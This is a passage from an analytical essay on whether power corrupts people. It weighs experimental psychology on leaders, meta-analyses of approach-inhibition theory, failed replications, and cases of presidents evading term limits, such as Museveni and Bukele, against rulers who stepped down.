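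The fourth option has a different problem because it triples the prize. Someone who would feel 100 points' worth of shame at breaking the standard, no matter by how much, would refuse 50 points but accept 150, even though their scruples hadn't weakened. Giurge and colleagues consider another possibility, that the milder antisocial option looks moderate next to a worse one. Their figures suggest this played a small part at most. The share of leaders choosing the milder option rose only from 25 to 29 percent when the fourth option was available, while 22 percent took the fourth option.

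One could object that bigger prizes are part of what power is. A president can take things that a clerk can't, and someone worried about presidents may not much care whether they behave badly because their scruples weakened or because the prize was larger. The objection seems right if the aim is to predict what people will do. It also fits the suspicion that most people are moderate because their means are limited, since their conduct could get worse without any change in their values. But if people behave worse only because the prize is larger, that isn't evidence that power corrupts them by changing what they care about.

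Bendahan and colleagues propose a better test, in which a researcher leaves a leader's dealings with one follower unchanged and adds new followers and options elsewhere. If the leader then treated the first follower worse, neither a bigger prize nor harm being spread thinly could explain it.

Testing people other than business students would also help. MacLellan cites experiments by Cadsby and Maynes in which nurses cooperated more than business and economics students did. Random assignment makes the groups within an experiment comparable, but it doesn't show whether nurses would respond to power as the students did. The leaders in the experiment also knew that nobody could identify or punish them, and few real leaders can be sure of that.

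### Do people revise the standard afterwards?

The formula holds the standard fixed, but people may also change their minds about what is fair after breaking their own standard. Rustichini and Villeval tested this with 83 students in Lyon (*Moral Hypocrisy, Power and Social Preferences*, 2014). The students first marked the range of splits they considered fair in three games, without knowing that they would later play the games. At least a week later they played for money, and then marked the fair ranges again.

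Many of the students violated their earlier judgments of what was fair. The gap between what they had said they would do and what they did was larger in the games where the other player couldn't retaliate. Afterwards, the more selfish players tended to widen the range they called fair, but the most selfish didn't widen it enough to cover their own choices, so they had been unfair even by their revised standards.

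This is close to what condition (e) of the test is meant to detect, a standard that changes for bad reasons. The students had learned nothing new about fairness except how it felt to have the money in front of them. However, all of them played the games, and Rustichini and Villeval acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of a student's choices from that of experience. The link with selfishness makes experience alone a less likely explanation, but a group that marked the ranges twice without playing would have been a useful check.

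The students' first answers already favoured the stronger player. When one player could divide the money and the other had no say, the middle of the range students considered fair gave the powerless player about 41 percent. Students who imagined being the powerless player also put the middle below half. People may therefore defer somewhat to power even in the standards they set before anyone has gained it.

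People can also hold others to a strict standard that they break themselves. In the first of five studies by Lammers (2010), powerful participants condemned cheating more than powerless ones did, but also cheated more.

Giurge and colleagues looked for a more general change in moral thinking. They used a questionnaire that had leaders weigh considerations in three dilemmas, such as whether a doctor should give an overdose of painkillers to a patient in pain. The score, which averaged 39, is the percentage of weight a person gives to principles such as justice and the common good. Leaders with three followers scored about six points lower than leaders with one, although the dilemmas were unrelated to the game.

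The results don't support the idea that power corrupts people's reasoning, which then corrupts their conduct. Extra followers lowered leaders' reasoning scores without making them more selfish. Leaders did become more selfish when they had the extra option, but their scores did not fall. Giurge and colleagues' planned model, in which power affects conduct through reasoning, fitted the data poorly. A model they tried afterwards showed a small effect of this kind, which disappeared when they controlled for age, gender and a few other things.

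### Which people change most

Bendahan and colleagues gave their participants a personality questionnaire weeks before the second experiment. Those who scored high on honesty made fewer antisocial choices at the start, but as their power grew, their conduct worsened about as much as everyone else's. The high-power group had only 72 leaders, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest protective effect of honesty, but it doesn't support the idea that honest people are immune.

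Testosterone showed the reverse pattern. It didn't clearly predict how leaders behaved at the start, but it did predict how much power changed them. Power made leaders behave worse whether their testosterone was high or low, but the effect was more than twice as large in those with high testosterone. The researchers measured testosterone in saliva and didn't alter it, so something correlated with it could be responsible. Men in the sample had over five times as much testosterone as women, so the effects of testosterone and sex are hard to separate completely, even though the analysis controls for sex.

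*No evidence for an association of testosterone and cortisol hair concentrations* (Massaccesi, Johnson-Ferguson and colleagues, 2024) measured testosterone in the hair of 1,002 young adults. Hair testosterone reflects about three months of exposure, and it didn't predict how much people gave away when they could divide money as they liked. This counts against the idea that people with high testosterone are just greedier. It doesn't contradict Bendahan and colleagues, who claim only that testosterone matters when power grows, because everyone in this study had the same power.

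Mead, Baumeister and colleagues (2018), in *Power Increases the Socially Toxic Component of Narcissism*, tested whether power makes people feel entitled. They told some participants that they would be the boss of a group task, with the right to evaluate the others and divide the earnings, and told the rest that everyone would have equal control. Participants filled in questionnaires while they waited for the task. Among people with high testosterone, the bosses scored higher on entitlement than those with equal control and were more willing to agree, for example, that a manager may sometimes take credit for a subordinate's idea. Being the boss made no difference among people with low testosterone.

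This support is weaker than it first appears. The two groups' difference in how power affected entitlement was not statistically significant (p = 0.091), though the difference for misuse of power was (p = 0.039). The group task never took place, so nobody had a chance to misuse power. Mead and colleagues also measured each person's testosterone relative to others of the same sex, a method Bendahan and colleagues reject, so "high testosterone" means different things in the two experiments.

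In *Does power corrupt or enable?*, DeCelles, DeRue and colleagues (2012) reach a more optimistic conclusion. They used a survey of working adults and a laboratory experiment to study moral identity, which is roughly how central being a moral person is to someone's self-image. Feeling powerful was associated with more selfish behaviour among people with a weak moral identity and less among people with a strong one. This suggests that power mainly lets people act on the values they already have.

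That is hard to reconcile with the finding that honest leaders got worse, but the study of those leaders looked at honesty as a personality trait and at power as having more followers or options, while the other research looked at moral identity and at feeling powerful. In a survey, it is also possible that behaving well makes some people feel powerful.

Leaders in Bendahan and colleagues' game can also use their power generously. When a leader gives up 10 points, a single follower gains 20, while three followers gain 60 between them. In Giurge and colleagues' version, 34 percent of leaders with one follower chose the even split, compared with 44 percent of those with three. The difference is in the direction DeCelles and colleagues would hope for, but with so few leaders it could easily be chance.

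## How well does the wider psychology of power hold up?

The leadership games belong to a much larger body of research, most of which builds on a theory that the psychologists Keltner, Gruenfeld and Anderson published in 2003. They assumed that people have two motivational systems, an approach system that makes them pursue rewards and an inhibition system that interrupts what they are doing and makes them watch for threats. Power should activate the approach system, because powerful people have many rewards within reach and few people able to interfere. People without power depend on others who can punish them, which should activate the inhibition system.

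The theory therefore predicts that powerful people notice rewards, feel good, make quick judgments and act without much restraint, while powerless people notice threats, feel bad, think carefully and hold back. Keltner and colleagues also expected powerful people to behave inappropriately more often, though they thought that having to answer to others could change this. Power could have all these effects without giving anyone a new desire. A manager who harasses an employee and a manager who finally speaks up about a safety fault may both be doing something they had long wanted to do.

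### Support for the theory

Sabey and colleagues (2025), in *The approach-inhibition theory of power*, tested these predictions with a meta-analysis that pooled 1,712 results from 813 samples and 269,534 people. They found the theory well supported. Power was linked more strongly to approach than to inhibition, so it seems to work more by increasing approach than by reducing inhibition. It also affected behaviour more through people's emotions than through their attention or thinking.

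A smaller meta-analysis, *Approach-Inhibition Theory of Power* (Wei and Jiao, 2024), pooled 261 results from 154 papers. Power had a correlation of 0.20 with approach behaviour and −0.14 with inhibited behaviour. Squaring these correlations gives the share of variation that power accounts for, which is about 4 percent for approach behaviour and 2 percent for inhibited behaviour. If half of a group had power and half acted boldly, a correlation of 0.20 would mean that about 60 percent of the powerful people acted boldly, compared with 40 percent of the others.

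Wei and Jiao also separated good approach behaviour, such as speaking up and sharing knowledge, from bad approach behaviour, such as dishonesty and aggression. Power correlated about equally with both (0.21 for good behaviour and 0.19 for bad).

Felt power accounted for 89 percent of the variation in approach behaviour that felt and actual power together explained. This matters when applying the results to presidents or billionaires, because a person who reports feeling powerful on a questionnaire may just be confident, and confident people speak up whether or not they control anything. However, Wei and Jiao counted several experimental methods, including role-playing, as felt power, so the comparison doesn't cleanly separate confidence from position.

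Tyler Sabey, who led the larger meta-analysis, compares power to caffeine, which "enhances or ignites what would normally be there." He explains in the W. P. Carey School of Business' *Why power makes people bolder* that he makes this comparison because power is associated with helping others and speaking up, but also with aggression, risky decisions and sexual harassment.

This reading is plausible, but it needs more support than the two lists of behaviours provide. To show that power strengthens people's existing inclinations, researchers have to know what each person would have done without power. Suppose four people differ in how inclined they are to help, with zero as the neutral point. The table shows how their inclinations change if power multiplies each one by 1.5, and if it instead makes everyone more selfish by one unit.

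| Person | Without power | Power multiplies by 1.5 | Power subtracts 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 1.5 | 0 |
| C | −1 | −1.5 | −2 |
| D | −2 | −3 | −3 |
| Average | 0 | 0 | −1 |

Comparing group averages can detect whether power corrupts people, because they would behave worse on average. It may entirely miss an amplifying effect, which would make people more different from one another but might not move the average.

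There is some direct evidence that power amplifies people's existing traits. *How Power Affects People* (Guinote, 2017) describes an experiment in which observers watched videos of groups without knowing which ones had power, and rated the members of powerful groups as more varied in personality. It also reviews an experiment by Chen and colleagues in which power made people who cared about others' needs more generous, and people who kept count of favours more self-interested. But the honest leaders in the experiment by Bendahan and colleagues got worse about as much as everyone else did.

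### Helping, with and without an audience

Zhu, He and Sun (2024), in *The effects of state power on prosocial behavior*, pooled 106 results from 48 papers, covering 14,871 people. In each experiment, researchers briefly made some participants feel more powerful than others, then measured how much they helped, donated or cooperated. The average effect of power was near zero and not significant. That fits amplification if the effects on helpful and unhelpful people roughly cancel out, but it also fits the simpler idea that feeling powerful for a few minutes does very little.

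The results varied widely between experiments, though, and whether anyone could see the helping explained part of the variation. When others could see it, powerful participants helped more by 0.75 standard deviations, so the average powerful participant helped more than about 77 percent of the less powerful ones. When nobody could see, powerful participants helped less by 0.37 standard deviations, although the margin of error just includes zero. Power also increased helping when the request stressed the benefit to the helper.

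The finding that power made people generous only where generosity would earn them admiration suggests that power makes people pursue status, but it comes from few experiments. Only ten results concern visible helping, and four of these seem to be two experiments counted twice. Zhu and colleagues list the pair once as unpublished work and again as a published article, with the same group sizes and proportion of women. These four results include the three largest effects, though a simple average of the other six is still about 0.6. In more than a dozen rows of their table, the estimate is also negative while the interval beside it is positive. Somebody probably reversed one sign and not the other, and the overall average depends on which sign is correct.

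One of the pooled experiments, by Dong and Bavik, varied whether helping was public or private and whether the request stressed the helper's own benefit or appealed to altruism. Power increased helping in public with either kind of request, and in private when the request stressed the helper's own benefit. It made no clear difference when the request was private and altruistic. With about 20 people in each group, these results are fragile, but they suggest that powerful people respond to rewards in general, including admiration. The approach system would produce the same pattern without any special desire for status.

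In *Elevated Power Promotes Prosocial Behavior More Than Elevated Status*, Hadar, Simchon and colleagues (2025) studied helping that could not improve the helper's reputation and might damage it. In experiments with 824 people, participants in high-power roles were more likely than those in high-status roles to prevent harm or offer help when doing so would hurt their reputation. In one of these experiments, the high-power participants were also more likely to do so than people with little power or status. Among another 150 people, those who felt more powerful gave away more when dividing resources anonymously, while those who felt they had more status gave away less. Among 1,135 Twitter users, those with higher status took longer to speak up on others' behalf.

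One explanation is that people with status have more to lose by annoying others, while people with power can manage without being liked. If so, power by itself may free people from worrying about status, but the results on visible helping suggest the opposite. Both sets of results can be right, because most of Hadar and colleagues' comparisons are with status, whereas Zhu and colleagues compared more power with less. The finding on anonymous giving is harder to reconcile with the one on unseen helping, but it is only a correlation, and generous people might feel more powerful for some other reason.

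### Corruption and culture

Whether power corrupts people may also depend on the values their culture has taught them. In four studies with a total of 447 people, Cai, Guinote and Kou (2023) measured attitudes to corruption, the abuse of discretion and bribe-taking, and compared participants in the United Kingdom and China. Power was associated with more corruption among individualists, who put personal goals first, and less among collectivists, who put the group first.

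It would also be strong evidence for amplification, because the same cause would push people with different values in opposite directions. But the studies averaged only about 112 people each, which is not many for detecting such a reversal. Zhu and colleagues found no significant difference between Eastern and Western samples in how power affected helping. Wei and Jiao found that felt power was more closely linked to approach behaviour in countries where people accept large inequalities of power, such as China. Approach behaviour includes dishonesty as well as speaking up, so this finding doesn't contradict Cai and colleagues, but it doesn't suggest that power is especially restraining in China either.

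Torelli and Shavitt made a related claim in 2010, that cultural values shape how people think about power. But according to FORRT's *Culture and concepts of power*, an entry in a public record of replications, a later attempt found that one form of collectivism did not predict how vividly people remembered using power to benefit others.

### Remembering power and having it

In the most widely used method, researchers ask some participants to write about a time when they had power over someone. Others write about a time when someone had power over them, or about an ordinary day. Remembering having power is meant to put people in a powerful frame of mind and so affect what they do next. In an early experiment, people who had written about having power were more likely to move a fan that was blowing cold air in their faces.

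Asking people to remember having power doesn't give them any. A student who writes about babysitting a cousin, for example, can't command anyone or take anything during the experiment. Participants can also tell what the experiment is about, so they may act the way they think powerful people act. *The problem of demand effects in power studies* (Khademi, Schmid Mast and colleagues, 2021) reports that 54 percent of the manipulations in a review of 399 experiments relied on this kind of method.

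They tested how much this matters with 1,632 people online. Some did the writing task. Others joined groups of seven, in which one person divided five lottery tickets among five others while the seventh looked on. The person dividing the tickets had real control over them but couldn't keep any. In a pretest, writing about power and dividing the tickets made people feel about equally powerful. But when participants were asked to pick the study's topic from a list and guess what the researchers expected, 39 percent of those who did the writing task were correct, compared with 20 percent of those in the ticket groups.

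Power made people say they were about 4 percent more willing to take risks. It had no detectable effect on the risks they took with real money, whether they were pumping up a digital balloon that might burst or choosing between a lottery and a sure sum. This was true of both methods, so the problem isn't only with the writing task. However, each ticket was worth about ten cents on average, and handing out a few of them barely tests what real power does. The effect on stated willingness also didn't differ significantly between the methods, so Khademi and colleagues showed that guessing could distort such studies but not that it had produced the earlier findings.

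This is less worrying because Guinote concludes that different ways of creating power in experiments generally have similar effects, and Zhu and colleagues found no significant difference between methods in how power affected helping. But this similarity would be less reassuring if most of the methods shared another weakness.

In *Low power individuals in social power research*, Schaerer, du Plessis and colleagues (2018) reviewed 399 studies and found that 64 percent compared people with high power to people with low power, without a neutral group. If the powerful group in such a study takes more risks, power may have made them bolder, or powerlessness may have made the others more timid. More than half of these studies nevertheless attributed the difference to high power. In new experiments with neutral groups, Schaerer and colleagues found that powerless people took less action than powerful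 people, but that both groups treated others as mere tools to the same extent. Some behaviour that looks like the effect of power may therefore come from being on either side of an unequal relationship.

### Findings that did not hold up

Several well-known findings have shrunk or vanished when other researchers repeated the experiments. Burgmer and Englich reported in 2012 that writing about power made people much better at golf and darts, by about 0.7 standard deviations. Cusack, Vezenkova and colleagues (2015), in *Direct and Conceptual Replications of Burgmer & Englich (2012)*, tested putting and another motor task with 603 people and found an effect of 0.09 standard deviations, with a margin of error that included zero. In their first experiment, the people who had written about power sank an average of 4.25 putts out of eight, compared with 4.05 for the others.

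Independent raters in that experiment could easily tell the stories about power from those about ordinary encounters. Oddly, the people who wrote about power still didn't report having felt significantly more in charge of the situation they described. Perhaps most people feel fairly in charge when they talk to a friend or order a coffee.

The best-known failure is power posing. Carney, Cuddy and Yap reported in 2010 that standing or sitting in an expansive posture raised testosterone, lowered the stress hormone cortisol and made people take more risks. As Khademi and colleagues recount, replications found that the poses made people say they felt more powerful but changed nothing else. *On power and its corrupting effects* (Tobore, 2023), a review that treats power as both corrupting and addictive, still cites the original claim as evidence of what power does to the body.

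Other attempts are harder to interpret. *Direct and Conceptual Replications of Galinsky Et Al. (2006) Experiment 1* (Calin-Jageman and Kasprzyk, 2017) tested whether power makes people worse at taking another person's perspective. One sample leaned in the expected direction, the others did not, and the combined result was compatible with an effect in either direction. *Replication of Study 1 in "Differentiating Social and Personal Power"* (Mayiwar and Lai, 2019) repeated an experiment on power over others and freedom from others' control, but did not reproduce its effects on approach. A reply in *Social and Personal Power* counted the result as a success because the two kinds of power had produced similar levels of approach, as the original experimenters predicted. But the levels would also be similar if neither kind of power affected approach.

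Defenders of the writing task think it works only under the right conditions. *Ease of Retrieval Moderates the Effects of Power* (Lammers, Dubois and colleagues, 2017) reports four experiments in which the effects of writing about power shrank or reversed when people had trouble remembering an example. In one, 100 people judged how acceptable it would be to break the speed limit when late for an appointment. Power made no significant difference overall, but people who easily remembered having power were more tolerant of speeding than people who easily remembered lacking it.

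This could explain some failed replications. If it does, though, the writing task seems even less suited to learning about powerful people, since a prime minister doesn't have to search for a memory of being in charge. Rinderknecht (2019), in *Effects of Participant Displeasure on the Social-Psychological Study of Power*, found that writing about power didn't improve the mood of online workers, who widely dislike the task. A different method, which they were more willing to take part in, did reproduce the results of an earlier experiment.

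These failures weaken the dramatic claims about golf and hormones more than the modest link between power and bold behaviour. They still give some reason to think the pooled estimates are too high, because any exaggeration in the original studies carries over into a meta-analysis. Wei and Jiao found little sign that researchers had left disappointing results unpublished, and published and unpublished results didn't differ significantly in Zhu and colleagues' analysis. But these checks can't correct for participants who guessed what the experimenter hoped to see.

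### New desires, or more freedom to pursue old ones?

Overall, the experiments fit better with the view that power makes people act more freely on what they already want than with the view that it makes them want status or gain. Guinote argues more specifically that power makes people pursue more intensely whichever goals are active at the time, which may come from their character, their job, the task in front of them or a new opportunity. In one of her experiments, powerful people paid more attention to information about work after describing a working day, and more to information about social life after describing a day off. In another experiment she cites, power made people more benevolent in tasks that called for helping and more selfish in tasks that highlighted personal gain.

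This is close to how a shard theorist would describe it, with different values guiding behavior in different settings. It also removes an ambiguity in the comparison with caffeine. If power strengthened all of a person's desires equally, their choices between those desires would stay the same. Suppose a father gives a weight of 5 to his daughter's school play and 4 to closing a deal, so he goes to the play. Multiplying both by 1.5 gives 7.5 and 6, and he still goes. But if he is at the office, where the deal is the active goal, and power multiplies only that weight, the deal outweighs the play by 6 to 5 and he stays at work. He still loves his daughter and has no new desires, but after a year of such evenings he will look a lot like someone who cares mainly about deals.

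Guinote reports that powerful people focus on their main goal and neglect secondary ones. In one experiment, they were more likely to underestimate how long their coursework would take, because they ignored everything else that might get in the way. In the models of Goodhart's law, this kind of neglect causes the damage.

A person's job may also supply the proxy. When researchers asked business managers in 15 countries to list important goals, the managers consistently put the growth of the business first. A manager with a great deal of power could pursue growth far past the point where it benefits anyone, without becoming any greedier. The wish to keep power may also come from the job. Guinote describes it as part of doing a powerful job effectively, and it is most visible when something threatens the person's position.

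We can learn much less from the experiments about whether years of power give people new ends. A memory exercise lasting a few minutes is too short for anyone to develop the love of money or power that Mill described, and researchers seldom ask participants beforehand what they would consider proper or enough. An evolved response of the kind Yudkowsky proposed should appear much sooner. The lack of any consistent drop in helping counts a little against his account, unless remembering a minor experience of power, such as babysitting, is not enough to trigger the response.

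## Do rulers stay past the limits they once accepted?

Unlike most participants in the experiments, a president with a term limit holds real power for years and took office under a written limit, usually after swearing to uphold the constitution that contains it. The limit is a number, so there is little doubt about when the president's time has run out.

The limit a ruler once accepted is still a weak standard for judging him. Someone who takes a job with a retirement age hasn't necessarily agreed that people ought to retire at that age, and a president may accept a limit only because he has to in order to take office. Breaking it shows that he went past what he accepted, but we need his own earlier statements to learn whether he also went past what he believed.

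### How many presidents try to stay

In *The Law and Politics of Presidential Term Limit Evasion*, Versteeg, Horley and colleagues (2020) surveyed the countries whose constitutions have limited presidential terms at any point since 2000. They found 234 occasions, in 106 countries, when an incumbent's last permitted term was due to end. They wrote a memo for each country on what the president did in the years before that date.

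They counted 60 attempts to stay, about a quarter of the 234, but many presidents never reach the end of their last term because they lose an election, die or fall in a coup. Of those who did reach it, at least a third tried to stay, or about half if the strongest democracies are excluded. About two-thirds of the attempts succeeded, and all the presidents who succeeded were men.

The 60 attempts include fewer than 60 presidents trying to extend their own time in office. Álvaro Uribe of Colombia appears twice, because he won an extra term in 2006 and failed to get another in 2010. Six attempts would have benefited a past or future president rather than the one in office.

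Versteeg and colleagues also had to decide what counts as trying to stay. They include Frederick Chiluba of Zambia, who dropped an amendment the day before it was due in parliament because he realised it might lose. They leave out Jerry Rawlings of Ghana, who admitted that he had wanted to stay but never tried because he knew it wouldn't work. This is a sensible way to count attempts, but it misses leaders like Rawlings, so the share who wanted to stay is at least a third.

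Their data stop in 2018. *Africa's Leaders for Life* (Noyes and Reece, 2024) counts fourteen African countries that have abolished or extended their term limits since 2002, and reports that 30 of the continent's 54 countries operate without any. *Overstaying Their Welcome* (Grothe and Vaughan, 2026), a count by the American organisation Freedom House, finds at least 36 countries worldwide whose current head of state changed the rules or benefited from a change. In 2025, presidents in six countries cleared the way to stay longer. Over 85 percent of the presidents seeking more time govern countries that Freedom House rates Not Free.

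Both pieces describe a worsening trend and may well be right, but their figures can't be compared with Versteeg and colleagues' one third, because they leave out everyone who reached a limit and left office. A count of sitting rulers can also grow without overstaying becoming more common, because a president who succeeds in staying can remain in the count for thirty years.

### Why they change the law instead of ignoring it

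None of the 60 attempts involved ignoring the constitution outright. In 40 of them, presidents mainly tried to amend it. Five presidents brought in a new constitution and argued that their earlier terms no longer counted, six used legal arguments or the courts to reinterpret the limit so that it no longer applied, six looked for a successor they could control, and three delayed elections.

This could mean that rulers like to think of themselves as law-abiding. The students in Lyon did something similar, but they widened their idea of fairness after taking more than they had called fair, whereas presidents change the rule before they exceed it.

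Versteeg and colleagues argue that rulers change term limits rather than ignore them out of self-interest. Everyone can tell when a president's time is up, so staying on illegally gives opponents an obvious grievance to rally around. China's government routinely violates the free speech clause of its constitution without amending it, but in 2018 the legislature amended the clause on terms so that Xi Jinping could serve more than two. A ruler who cared about obeying the law for its own sake would have followed or amended the free speech clause too.

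An earlier study that Versteeg and colleagues cite found nine leaders who simply ignored their limits, all between 1870 and 1993. Rulers' opinions of themselves probably haven't changed much since then, but autocrats now depend more on elections, parties and courts to look legitimate. In 46 of the 60 attempts, the leader had first come to power in a democratic election.

On the other hand, Xi had almost no opposition to fear, since 2,958 of 2,964 delegates voted for the change. He could probably have stayed without it, but he or his party wanted it anyway, so some rulers may be trying to convince themselves as well as others. Formally changing the rules at least shows that these men knew they were passing the limit.

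### Museveni's four limits

Yoweri Museveni of Uganda is a better case than most because he kept announcing limits on his own rule. In 1986, the year his rebel army took the capital, he made his best-known remark, blaming Africa's problems on "leaders who want to overstay in power."

A BBC profile that the Kenyan broadcaster Capital FM reprinted, *He once criticised African leaders who cling to power* (2026), traces Museveni's criticism of such leaders to a collection of his writing from 1986. Newspapers often place the line in his victory speech, as the Daily Monitor's *Ruling for long is good* does, but it isn't in the text of his swearing-in speech of 29 January 1986, which the same paper printed in *Museveni 24 Years Later*. In that speech, he promised a parliament directly elected by the people, asked Ugandans not to confuse his movement with groups that overthrow a bad government and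 turn out worse, and said he disliked being called "Excellency."

The Ugandan newspaper The Observer has collected his later promises, which the table sets beside what he did.

| When | The limit | What he did |
|---|---|---|
| 1986 | An interim government of at most four years | Enlarged the governing council in 1989 and stayed |
| 1995 | Out of public life at 55 | Ran in 2001, aged 56 |
| 2001 | One last term | Ran in 2006, after parliament removed the term limit |
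| Before 2017 | Not beyond the age of 75 | Ran in 2021, aged 76, after parliament removed the age limit |

In his 2001 election manifesto, Museveni offered himself for "the last presidential term" so that he could arrange an orderly succession. *Museveni Reminded Of Pledge To Step Down* (Kakande, 2004) reports the passage as quoted by a rival. *Museveni backtracks on succession* (Ross, 2004) recounts that in 2003 Museveni himself proposed reconsidering the two-term limit, at a conference of his movement's senior members. Members of parliament who openly supported the change then received close to $3,000 each, officially to consult their constituents.

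In January 2026, Uganda's electoral commission declared Museveni the winner of a seventh term with 71.65 percent of the vote. *Uganda's election ends with another term for Museveni* (Oelofse, 2026) describes at least ten reported deaths, an internet shutdown and African observers who condemned the "intimidation, arrests and abductions" of opponents. The term runs until 2031, when he will be 86.

Museveni has responded to most of this. He wrote that he had kept the four-year promise because the enlarged council of 1989 was a different group from the one that took power. He has said that his remark about overstaying referred to leaders who stay without elections. He made a similar argument in Al Jazeera's *Q&A* (2022), noting that Uganda votes every five years and that the United States long had no two-term rule.

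Museveni's explanation is coherent, but it doesn't fit his own record very well. Uganda held no presidential election under him until 1996, ten years after he took power and six years after the interim government should have ended. The 1989 elections were indirect and only for the council. He also didn't treat an election as sufficient when Milton Obote, a rival, returned to the presidency through the 1980 general election. Museveni went to war against him, saying that Obote had rigged the vote. Quite possibly he had, but then a vote excuses a long stay only if it is fair, and Museveni's opponents say that his elections were rigged too.

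Museveni has also argued that long rule makes him better at the job. In 2017 he said he was so experienced that someone could wake him at night and he would know what was happening, according to Africanews' *Uganda's Museveni says ruling for a short time bad for Africa* (2017). In Sahara Reporters' *Ugandan Leader Museveni Defends About 40 Years In Office* (2026), he asks why the country wouldn't want to use him while he is neither dead nor senile. Experience does help, but every year in office adds to it, so by this argument the incumbent is always the best candidate and will be a better one next time. A revised standard should still include a point at which a ruler must leave. Under this one, he would have to leave only if he became senile, and he is unlikely to be the first to notice that.

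Condition (d) of the test for having gone too far concerns whether the excess merely served some other aim. Museveni's supporters can point to Uganda's output, which rose from $3.9 billion in 1986 to $53.9 billion in 2024, according to DW's *Uganda at a crossroads as Museveni begins new term* (2026). That is roughly a fourfold rise per person before adjusting for inflation. Most Ugandans also seem to credit him with a long period of stability. He says he stays for their sake. While campaigning for his seventh term, he said he had no problem leaving and that "the issue is you, Uganda," according to New Vision's *I have no problem leaving power, says Museveni*.

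But Museveni hasn't been willing to let a capable ally take over. In the 1997 edition of his memoir, he wrote that Uganda now had people of presidential calibre and that he would be among the first to back them. A few years later, he was saying that only he had the vision to lead. Eriya Kategaya, who had been in the struggle with him since 1971, opposed removing the term limit and lost his cabinet post, along with two colleagues. By May 2026, Museveni still hadn't officially named a successor.

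The promises may have been insincere from the start, since several could have helped Museveni win allies as a rebel or votes as a candidate. If so, power gave him the chance to do what he had always intended. But Kategaya, the best available witness to what the younger Museveni intended, told Ross that he had never believed his friend would try to change the constitution. He thought that after 18 years power "can go to your head," and that Museveni could hardly distinguish himself from the movement or the country any more. Kategaya had just lost his job and was not a neutral witness, but he had known Museveni for over thirty years and had apparently taken him at his word.

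### Bukele, Ortega and Ouattara

Nayib Bukele of El Salvador said in a television interview in 2013, when he was the mayor of a small town, that the constitution let a person be president 80 times, but never twice in a row. According to El Salvador Now's *Bukele in 2013* (2023), he said the rule was meant to keep a president from using power to stay in power. He also said that quarrels between state institutions could be a good sign, because they showed independence.

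Nayib Bukele became president of El Salvador in 2019. In 2021 his allies installed new judges in the constitutional court, and they ruled that he could run again. Bukele argued that successful countries allow re-election and that the people should be able to keep a policy they like. "Why discard the path if it's working?" he asked (Gressier and Sanz, 2022, *Bukele Announces He Will Seek Reelection in 2024 despite Constitutional Ban*). He won in 2024 and later said that he wouldn't seek a third consecutive term (ABC News, *El Salvador President Nayib Bukele says security sustainable*).

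In July 2025 El Salvador's legislature voted 57 to 3 to let President Bukele run again, Michigan Public (2025) reported. The reform allowed indefinite re-election, lengthened the presidential term to six years and brought the next election forward to 2027. According to El Salvador Now's *Bukele Says He Would Like to Govern "Ten More Years"* (2026), the legislature approved and ratified all this in a single session without prior debate. Reuters' *Following term-limit reforms, El Salvador's President says he could remain in power* (2025) describes a December 2025 interview in which Bukele said that he would stay ten more years if it were up to him, and that he had originally agreed with his wife to leave politics in 2029.

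Bukele's reported agreement with his wife is a bit like Carnegie's note to himself. A private commitment is better evidence of a real standard than a speech, but we have only Bukele's word for this one, and he mentioned it while explaining why he might stay. The 2013 interview is on tape, but in it he describes a rule and its purpose without quite saying that he agrees with it. One of his reasons for changing course, the fall in gang violence under his government, was new, and a voter could reasonably want that to continue. Another, that other countries allow re-election, was already true in 2013, so he can't have learned it in office.

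Daniel Ortega of Nicaragua left less of a record of what limits he accepted, so we have to infer them from the cause he fought for. He helped lead the Sandinista revolution, which in 1979 overthrew the Somozas, a family that had ruled for over forty years. He lost the 1990 election and handed over power. After he returned to office in 2007, judges and then legislators removed the obstacles to his re-election, and he made his wife vice-president and, in 2025, co-president. The purpose of the revolution was to end one family's rule, though Ortega might say that he objected only to the Somozas and not to family rule in general. His case also shows that a ruler who gives up power once may not do so again. In 1990 he had lost a closely observed election, and after 2007 he took care not to face another like it.

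Alassane Ouattara of Côte d'Ivoire probably had the most defensible reason for changing his mind. He said before the 2020 election that he wouldn't run, then ran after his chosen successor died. Noyes and Reece treat this as one more evasion, and he did rely on the argument that a new constitution had restarted the count of his terms, but he couldn't have planned for the death. However, an emergency of this kind should be over within one term, and Grothe and Vaughan include Côte d'Ivoire among the six countries where presidents cleared the way to stay longer in 2025.

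### Rulers who left

George Washington, the usual example of a ruler who gave up power, also went past a limit he had set himself. In June 1783, as commander of the American army, he told the states that he would take no further part in public business, but six years later he became president. He looks like Museveni under conditions (a) to (c), because his power grew, he had put a standard on record, and he went past it.

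They differ on the remaining conditions. Washington came back to help set up a new system of government, and nearly everyone who might have been his rival wanted him to. He asked James Madison to draft a farewell address in 1792 but let others talk him into a second term, then left in 1797 although no law required it. He had an aim beyond holding office, and he stopped once others could carry it on.

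Nelson Mandela became president of South Africa in 1994. The constitution allowed him a second term, but he said well before the end of his first that he wouldn't seek one, and in 1999 he handed over to his deputy, Thabo Mbeki. He was 80 by then, which may have been a reason to leave, but Uganda's Yoweri Museveni began his seventh term at 81. Festus Mogae, who left Botswana's presidency in 2008 after ten years, says in DW's *Africa's authoritarian leaders* (2017) that leaders do relatively well for the first ten or fifteen years and then decline, as boxers and footballers do. Museveni once said something similar about presidents over 75.

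Julius Nyerere of Tanzania is harder to classify. He resigned as prime minister within weeks of independence to rebuild his party, but he then served as president for 23 years, mostly in a state with one legal party. He stepped down in 1985 and chaired that party until 1990. A critic could say that he overstayed, even though he left gracefully.

The Roman emperor Diocletian had no term limit. He took power in 284, shared it with Maximian and later with two junior emperors, and abdicated in 305. He had been seriously ill, and a hostile contemporary wrote that one of the junior emperors pushed him out, so his later refusal to return is better evidence that he was willing to give up power. When former colleagues asked him to come back in 308, he reportedly answered that they wouldn't ask if they could see the vegetables he had grown. Maximian, who had abdicated on the same day as Diocletian,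 was claiming the throne again within two years.

Jigme Singye Wangchuck, the fourth king of Bhutan, faced the least outside pressure of any of these rulers. He inherited the throne at 16, so he hadn't fought for power. In 1998 he gave up day-to-day government to a cabinet elected by the national assembly, and had the assembly adopt a procedure for removing a king. He abdicated in 2006, at 51, and the constitution he commissioned requires kings to retire at 65. The throne still went to his son. And in the early 1990s his government had driven out around 100,000 Nepali-speaking people, so rulers who limit their own time in power evidently aren't always restrained in other ways.

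| Ruler | Earlier standard | Did he pass it? | Where the test fails or is in doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Museveni | Several, in his own words | Yes, each time | The promises may have been insincere |
| Bukele | Described a rule in 2013 | Yes, in 2024 | He may never have endorsed the rule |
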